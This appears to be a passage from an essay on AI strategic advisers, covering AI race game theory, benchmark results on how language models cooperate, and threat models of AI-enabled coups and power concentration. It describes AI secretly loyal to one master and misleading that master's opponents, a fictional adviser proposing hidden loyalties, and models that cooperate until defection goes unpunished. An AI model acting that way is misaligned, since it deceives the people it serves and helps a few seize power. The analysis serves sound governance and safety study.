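A correction also has to reach both sides. If A learns that winning is worth 3 but B still believes it is worth 5, B will race. A knows this, so A should race too.

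The five company heads described earlier, each of whom would slow down if the others did, are in a stag hunt. If one racer is enough to spoil the pause, each of them must be more than two-thirds sure that the other four will keep it. Being 90% sure of each is not quite enough, because if they decide independently, the chance that all four keep it is about 66%. Sensible precautions can also reduce this trust. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. A developer that keeps buying chips during a pause, in case a rival cheats, may convince the others that it is about to break the pause itself.

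### Choosing how many precautions to drop

Real developers also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

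A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own. They consider three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

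In a simple example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows anything about these capabilities, a team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At full safety these effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut precautions.

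If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A weak team takes risks because it has little chance otherwise, while a strong one expects to win and wants its AI to work.

If both teams know both capabilities, the one that is behind drops all its precautions, since it gets nothing from its rival's success. The leader can then afford only as much safety as it has lead. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

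| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0% | 75% | 60% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's capability makes the uneven race safe, because the leader can win without taking any risks, but it makes the close race between strong teams much more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, a high risk requires both to be weak, but when they also know each other's, it requires only that they be close in capability. As the maximum capability, µ, rises, weak pairs become rare more quickly than close pairs. At µ = 4, the average risk is 8% when each team knows only its own capability and 23% when each also knows its rival's.

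In this model, more information sometimes lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of at most 1, the risk is 42% when both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, and 56% when each knows only its own. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two in the example above, the risk is 60% even when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and about 67% in the other two cases.

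A good AI adviser would tell a company how promising its own research is, and then how far along its rivals are. Most companies would pay for both. In the two-team example, the first piece of advice raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%, and the second raises it to 42%.

### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, using a number, m, to set how decisive a small lead is. A team that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30.

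In the plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, sharing the information makes the race safer. When luck matters a lot, even closely matched rivals gain little by cutting precautions, so they quickly stop. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability is slower to become careful. But two teams that know neither team's capability are never in more danger than two that each know their own.

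Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. An accurate count might have calmed that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik, the Americans saw that they were close behind, sped up their delayed programme and launched one of their own four months later. These cases make the two effects plausible but don't really test the model, because a rushed satellite could hardly cause a global disaster.

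It is unclear how decisive a small lead (m) would be in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology refines an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into results. Those conditions fit scaling up last year's model better than searching for a new idea. Advisers with good research taste might raise m by reducing the role of luck. Information about rivals would then become more dangerous just as AI made it easier to get.

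Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, since several companies release powerful models during the race. A careful team can suffer from its rival's carelessness even if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful. If the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk of disaster, enmity is 0.9, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each team chooses up to 45% less safety than it would if only the winner could cause a disaster.

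### What language models do in these games

Researchers have had language models play many such games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Each played one round of a prisoner's dilemma 100 times:

| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
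|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% |

Li and Shirado also put models in groups of four for ten rounds of a game in which players could contribute points to a common fund, which was doubled and shared equally. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from the others' contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less the group earned. Anyone comparing the two models' earnings within a mixed group would have chosen o1 as the better adviser.

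Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found something similar when players could also reward and punish one another. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed a quarter or less of its money 69% of the time, while four non-reasoning models never contributed so little. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, never contributed so little at its medium setting either, so reasoning does not always make models selfish.

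These models are now old, and newer results fit the simple story less well. For *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four kinds of dilemma. When the game lasted a single round, all the modern models nearly always refused to cooperate, whether or not they reasoned first. Refusing was the right choice under that instruction, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. Li and Shirado gave their models no such goal, so their result is more a measure of what models assume a player wants.

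*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games that mostly lasted ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its reasoning ability did. Over successive releases, the rate fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% among Google's. The comparison across models is rough because the most advanced ones played only against fixed strategies, including one that always cooperates, while smaller models also played one another. Still, a ministry that upgrades its AI adviser might get quite different advice about the same treaty.

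In Affonso's most worrying result for a pause, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. If the winner of an AI race would gain a lasting advantage, rivals would have no later chance to punish a defection at the end of the race. An adviser could support a pause for years, pass every test of its good faith, and then recommend breaking the agreement when it mattered most.

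*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used situations closer to real advice. In one, a defence minister explains that a rival state is developing autonomous weapons and must decide whether to accept limits or press ahead. Two copies of the same model each took one side. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas of this kind, both copies cooperated 47% of the time on average, with rates of 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

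In 317 stag hunts, where both sides do best by cooperating, models still cooperated only 57% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 cooperated 31% of the time, less than in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash behaved more as a self-interested strategist should, cooperating 18% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the stag hunt. Racing in a stag hunt can be sensible for a player who has little reason to trust the other. But better strategic judgment could do the most good in these games, and several leading models played them badly.

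The wording mattered too. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. An official who summarises a dispute in a table of payoffs may get more selfish advice than one who describes it in words.

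Advisers may also disagree about which partners deserve cooperation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) found that models agreed closely when judging someone who had cooperated with a person of good reputation, but varied when the partner had a bad one. In simulations, these differences could considerably change how much people cooperated. Rival governments are likely to think badly of each other, which is the situation where the models' judgments vary most.

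### One adviser for both sides

Goldhaber argues that shared access to excellent strategic advice turns an adversarial game into a cooperative one. This is plausible for the stag hunt. If A and B trust the same adviser, each can learn that winning is worth only 3, that the other has learned it too, and that both know this. (Different advisers with different attitudes to risk could undo the effect.) But if the adviser tells them both that winning is worth 5, each will be more certain that the other will race.

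Sharing one adviser might also change the game by making the two sides' choices match. If A and B each let a copy of the same AI decide, and the copies always decide alike, the results can only be 4 each or 2 each. Philosophers disagree about whether A's copy should take this into account. On causal decision theory, it should ignore the match and race, because its choice doesn't cause the other copy's. On evidential decision theory, it should pause, because its choice is good evidence about the other's. If A's copy expects B's to match it with probability s and otherwise to race, pausing is worth 4s and racing is worth 2, so on this theory it should pause whenever s is above one half.

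In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but stopped at higher levels. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A rival could exploit such a model by pretending to be similar to it.

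Giving two developers the same advice does not guarantee that they make the same decision, because people can ignore advice. Suppose a shared adviser tells both developers to pause, and B's directors follow its advice 90% of the time. A's directors expect a 90% chance that B will pause, whatever A does. In the stag hunt, pausing is worth 3.6 to A's directors and racing is worth 2.9, so they should take the advice. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing is also worth 3.6 but racing is worth 4.7, so they should ignore it.

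Cobben and colleagues tested something like a shared adviser, a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. Across all their games, it raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to about 93%. Binding contracts added only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts raised the share of games that ended in a crash from 6% to 38%, and exchanging messages raised it to 26%, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight. The mediator's success is encouraging, but the researchers told the models that it was trustworthy, and real rivals would have to find that out for themselves.

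Tewolde and colleagues gave their mediators more power. A player could let a mediator decide for it, knowing the mediator's plan in advance. One such plan was to cooperate if every player delegated and to defect otherwise. The models proposed the mediators and voted on them. They achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without help, about 70% with mediators, and 80% with contracts that moved points between players. Tewolde and colleagues prove that both arrangements can make full cooperation stable, but universal defection remains stable too, so each player still needs some reason to expect the others to take part. The game also enforced every contract automatically, but no court can enforce a contract between two great powers that way.

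Inspections could partly replace that enforcement. Suppose A and B agree to pause, and each will start racing if inspectors catch the other racing. One that races secretly gets 5 if it isn't caught and 2 if it is, because then both race. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating an honest partner is worth 5 − 3d on average, which is less than the 4 from keeping the agreement when d is above one third. So even fairly poor inspections can make an agreement worth keeping when winning really is worth 5.

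Better inspections also reduce how much each side has to trust the other at the start, because an honest developer that catches a cheat gets 2 instead of nothing. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a developer has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival is honest before it signs and keeps the agreement. If they catch 90%, it only has to be about 11% sure.

### What a loyal adviser would keep to itself

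Suppose A's adviser discovers that winning is worth 5, while B believes it is worth 3 and is about to pause. A gets 5 if the adviser recommends racing and doesn't tell B, but only 2 if it tells B, because then both race. An adviser loyal only to A would therefore keep the discovery from B and from any adviser the two sides share.

In the stag hunt, A does best when both pause, so an adviser loyal to A has a good reason to be open. But B can't rely on what the adviser says. Even if A planned to race, it would prefer B to pause, because A would then get 3 instead of 2. The adviser would therefore promise that A was going to pause whether or not this was true. For B to believe the promise, the adviser must owe honesty to B as well as to A, or inspectors must be able to check whether A pauses.

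An adviser that serves both sides has a different problem with secrets. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling two rivals that they are far apart makes the race safer, so the adviser would have reason to tell them then and say nothing when they are close. But once the rivals understood this policy, they would take silence to mean that they were close. The adviser might do better to promise never to discuss either side's progress with the other.

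A company that expects to win the race has little reason to accept a pause with inspections, and a loyal adviser would tell it to refuse. *The IAEA Solution* examines a different bargain, in which the side that is behind gives up the dangerous technology and the leader keeps its lead in it but shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the rivals.

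## What happens if only a few have superhuman strategic advice?

A bargain that lets the leading side stay ahead may prevent a race, but also leaves one company or government with the best AI. If that AI gives far better strategic advice than anyone else can get, the people who control it may be able to outmanoeuvre everyone who is supposed to restrain them.

Suppose a president wants to stay in office after his term ends, and his AI adviser can predict how each judge, general and party leader would respond to anything he might try. If the opposition has an equally good adviser, it can foresee his moves and prepare for them. If it has only human advisers, it may not understand what he is doing until it is too late to stop him.

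### Coups with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. The systems they have in mind are far more capable than those of 2025 and would surpass the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. They describe three dangers. An army or government might replace its staff with AI that obeys one leader. Someone might train AI to secretly serve them while appearing to serve its users. And a few people might have exclusive access to certain AI abilities.

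In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers take power by force or threat, from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power until none are left. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson thinks these countries are more vulnerable to executive coups, and cites Venezuela as a democracy that became authoritarian this way.

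A head of state could use strategic advice to win elections by large majorities, choose allies and find legal loopholes. Politicians already do all this, but AI could give one of them the equivalent of a million lawyers and campaign managers who never tire, object or talk to the press. Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers selectively against opponents.

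The main problem for an officer planning a coup is who other officers expect to win. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers don't want to fight one another and mostly want to be on the winning side. A small force can therefore succeed if everybody else believes it has already won. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could give them all that impression at once, even if the advice the plotters themselves received was not especially good.

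The head of an AI company would probably have exclusive access to the advice by default, because the company builds the model, but would have no army or legal authority. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. A manufacturer would need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if robots replaced soldiers and one company's AI designed all the weapons.

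Good advice would also make both loyalty dangers worse. A head of state could ask how to persuade the army to accept robots that obey only him, and whether the robots were loyal enough to support a coup. A company leader with a far more advanced AI than anyone else's could use it to hide a secret loyalty from outside auditors. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access to good advice, because an AI can give its best advice to its real master and mislead his opponents. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a national AI project worries that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon. His private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he eventually surrounds the White House with robots.

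### What advice can do without force or office

Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access to superhuman strategic advice would be enough for a coup without obedient AI in the army or government. He expects a plotter to use the advice mainly to get such AI installed. But he thinks obedient AI could be enough without exclusive advice, since a president whose robots will follow any order has little need for a brilliant plan.

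He also mentions a military coup in Ghana that was so unpopular that the new rulers eventually returned power to a more democratic government. A good adviser might have warned them, but it could not have made people cooperate. Advice therefore probably helps most when somebody already has power. A head of state has staff, supporters and legal authority, and a better plan makes all of them more useful. An outsider with the same adviser would first have to acquire money or office, which takes time and attracts attention.

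This might stop being true if one side's lead were large enough. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes an "overwhelming cognitive advantage" that could let a group rapidly build a secret army or persuade others to give up power. 80,000 Hours admits that this sounds like science fiction. Forethought also concedes that nobody knows how far AI can surpass people at campaigning and making political deals. Even a perfect campaign may be able to do only so much for an unpopular candidate.

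Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will build superintelligent AI and that their leaders will use it to gain at least a little more power. He gives a roughly 40% chance that someone would then take a really outrageous step, such as building a secret loyalty into the AI, and a roughly 40% chance that the plan would work if they did. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he lowers to about 10% because the earlier steps are also uncertain. He then wonders whether the figure should be higher, because the coup could come from either a company or the government.

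The estimate depends heavily on those two guesses. It would be 4% if both were 20%, and 36% if both were 60%. It also covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, so the chance of one that relied on advice alone should be much lower.

### Power without a coup

Hadshar thinks a few people could gain extreme power while everyone else still had the vote. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she imagines a future United States in which small groups within the parties choose candidates with the help of AI that favours the companies behind it. Almost nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and influences public opinion on questions such as whether AI deserves rights.

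This resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, except that a few people gain the influence that everyone else loses. Strategic advice would help them gain that influence. Hadshar expects the organisations with the best AI to understand events sooner and make better deals, for instance by giving rivals something they want in return for not interfering. She considers this kind of soft power more likely than robot armies.

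The same organisations might also supply everyone else's advice. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council's economic models, which run on one company's technology, predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. Most citizens' personal AI advisers come from the same two companies, and these advisers argue that the merger serves the national interest.

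Qureshi asked why people wouldn't distrust what AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people believe plenty of what they read on the internet, and that events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. People might stop using the advice if it became bad enough, so she worries more about advice that is only slightly biased. Such bias is not inevitable, since GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI in the *Value Leakage* experiment. But a company would have much more reason to bias advice about a merger it wanted to influence than to tilt a forecast about language models.

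Hadshar's scenario depends on AI that can do most or all human work. She told Qureshi in December 2025 that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI never improved beyond its level at the time. But she thinks such concentration could last if AI became much better. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a group that controlled the whole world would have no rivals.

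### How long a lead lasts

The best models that companies sell access to are currently only months ahead of the best ones that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer than Kimi's. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared the leading downloadable model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability with earlier commercial ones. None of these figures measures how well models give strategic advice.

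People inside a company have a longer lead because they can use a model before its release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a company keeps a model to itself for three months, and developers of downloadable models match it three months after its release. The company's leaders are then three months ahead of paying customers and six months ahead of anyone who relies on downloads.

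How much a few months matter depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that downloadable models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can finish. In its analysis, the task length of closed models, the ones nobody can download, doubles every 5.5 months, so they can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long. With the same lag and faster progress, the difference would be much larger:

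| Time for closed models' task length to double | How many times longer their tasks would be |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 |
| 2.75 months | 3 |
| 1.1 months | 16 |

The lag would shrink if rivals could use AI to speed up their own research. But Forethought gives several reasons it might grow: fewer companies will be able to afford the largest training runs, governments may merge projects for security, and companies may hold dangerous models back for longer.

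All this is a reason to want strategic ability early. Davidson expects it to arrive later than coding and mathematics, where feedback is easier to get. If it arrives only after AI has automated AI research, one laboratory may have it while everybody else is far behind. If developers train it sooner, several companies will probably have it within months of one another, and their customers soon afterwards. Someone could still gain a monopoly on much better advice later, but courts and legislatures would already have good advisers of their own.

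### Restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, access through its Project Glasswing programme to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI later judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws.

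Anthropic used its exclusive access to help others defend themselves, and the access did not stay exclusive for long. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. According to Raschka's figures, anyone could download a model with a higher overall score than Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest, about seven months after Project Glasswing began.

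But Anthropic also decided who could prepare first. A hospital or small country outside the programme had to wait, and no agreed rules governed the choice. OpenAI similarly said in September that it would at first limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restrictions like these may not give organisations much time to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

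Discoveries about cryptography are an even clearer case of restricted knowledge. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that did not affect any system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the American government, but restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

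This case is partly reassuring. Two companies separately found weaknesses, so neither could have counted on being the only one that knew about them, and both told the government. Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and argue that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

It is also a little alarming, because for a time a few people in two companies and one government knew about weaknesses in systems that nearly everyone uses, and outsiders couldn't check what they were doing with that knowledge. Publishing the harmless attacks and withholding the dangerous ones was sensible. But if companies treat every ability this way, the public will know least about the abilities most useful for seizing power.

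Restricting access works best when defenders can use the extra time to fix weaknesses. Banks can fix their software before attackers get a model like Mythos, but voters have no similar fix for persuasion. Still, a legislature with early access to a powerful AI strategic adviser could ask it which gaps in the law a future president might exploit, and then close them. Forethought recommends this kind of defensive use, monitored by several independent groups.

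### Sharing widely or keeping access narrow

Giving more people an ability makes it harder for one of them to dominate the rest, but it also makes it more likely that a reckless person will get it. Which effect is larger depends on whether other people with the ability can stop its misuse.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the ability, independently of the others. A power grab might fail if even one honest holder saw it coming and opposed it. An attack on a hospital's computers might succeed if just one holder tried it:

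| Number of holders | Chance that no honest holder exists to stop a power grab | Chance that at least one holder would attack the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The numbers are invented, and real holders are never fully independent, since one government could pressure five companies at once. But the example shows why the same policy can be right for strategy and wrong for hacking. A plotter needs better advice than his opponents, so he loses his advantage if they get the same adviser.

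Forethought reaches a similar conclusion and recommends different degrees of sharing for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy | The public where possible, and otherwise many independent groups |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Employees and auditors |
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

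Recent experience supports caution about hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that a downloadable model could cheaply produce working attacks on a web browser.

Strategic advice also has harmful uses that other people's advisers can't prevent. If good advice helps a careless company release a dangerous model sooner, the company can do harm even if all its rivals have the same adviser. Forethought thinks that sharing strategic ability widely is unlikely to be catastrophic. That seems right when the misuse is fraud or ruthless lobbying, but it is less certain when the users are AI developers, who could cause a catastrophe by mistake and, as described earlier, may gain more from advice than their regulators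 do.

80,000 Hours considers a broader case for concentrating power. A single AI developer would have no rival to race against, a single dominant country would have no equal to fight, and fewer people could misuse biological weapons. But rivals might take much bigger risks if they thought the winner would control everything. The losers would also depend on the winner's kindness, and someone willing to seize power may well be unkind.

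### Preventing a monopoly on advice

One remedy is to have several independent AI developers. Davidson told AXRP that even two would help a good deal, because each could examine the other's systems for secret loyalties. An army could use both, with one company's AI controlling a robot and the other's able to shut it down. But the developers may not stay independent, since one company could pull far ahead or a government could merge them all into one project. Davidson thinks a well-designed single project might still be safer than today's lightly regulated companies, though he would prefer several well-regulated ones. MacAskill's proposed international project would avoid part of the problem by leaving strategic advice to companies.

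Forethought also wants regulators, auditors, company employees and legislators from several parties to have access to the best systems. For strategy, trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. But outsiders can't ask for access to a model they don't know exists, and they would also need comparable computing power.

Hadshar and Qureshi raised the further concern that a remedy may only move power from one group to another. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup, but officials could abuse the control it gives them. A tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help plotters. Giving access to rival parties and separate branches of government reduces this danger, because they have reason to watch one another. It would do much less in a country where one party already controls the legislature and the courts.

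Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with power grabs. But much of the help a plotter would want looks like ordinary legal research or lobbying, and the plan may not be apparent from any single conversation. Forethought therefore suggests that companies keep records and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The most powerful users might still demand a version without this training, so security staff would have to be able to refuse even the chief executive.

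Rules that tie AI to the law could also be too strict. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that American independence was presumably illegal under British law. If California tried to secede illegally with most of the country's support, human soldiers could decide for themselves what to do, but an automated army's developers would have settled the question in advance, perhaps without noticing. Davidson thought this was a good objection. He suggested, as one option, that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. This would at least stop the judges from using the AI to stage their own coup.

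A determined leader might remove any of these protections. Forethought replies that many people who would seize power are opportunists, who would try only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. Removing a safeguard also takes time and often needs someone else's agreement, so others have a chance to notice.
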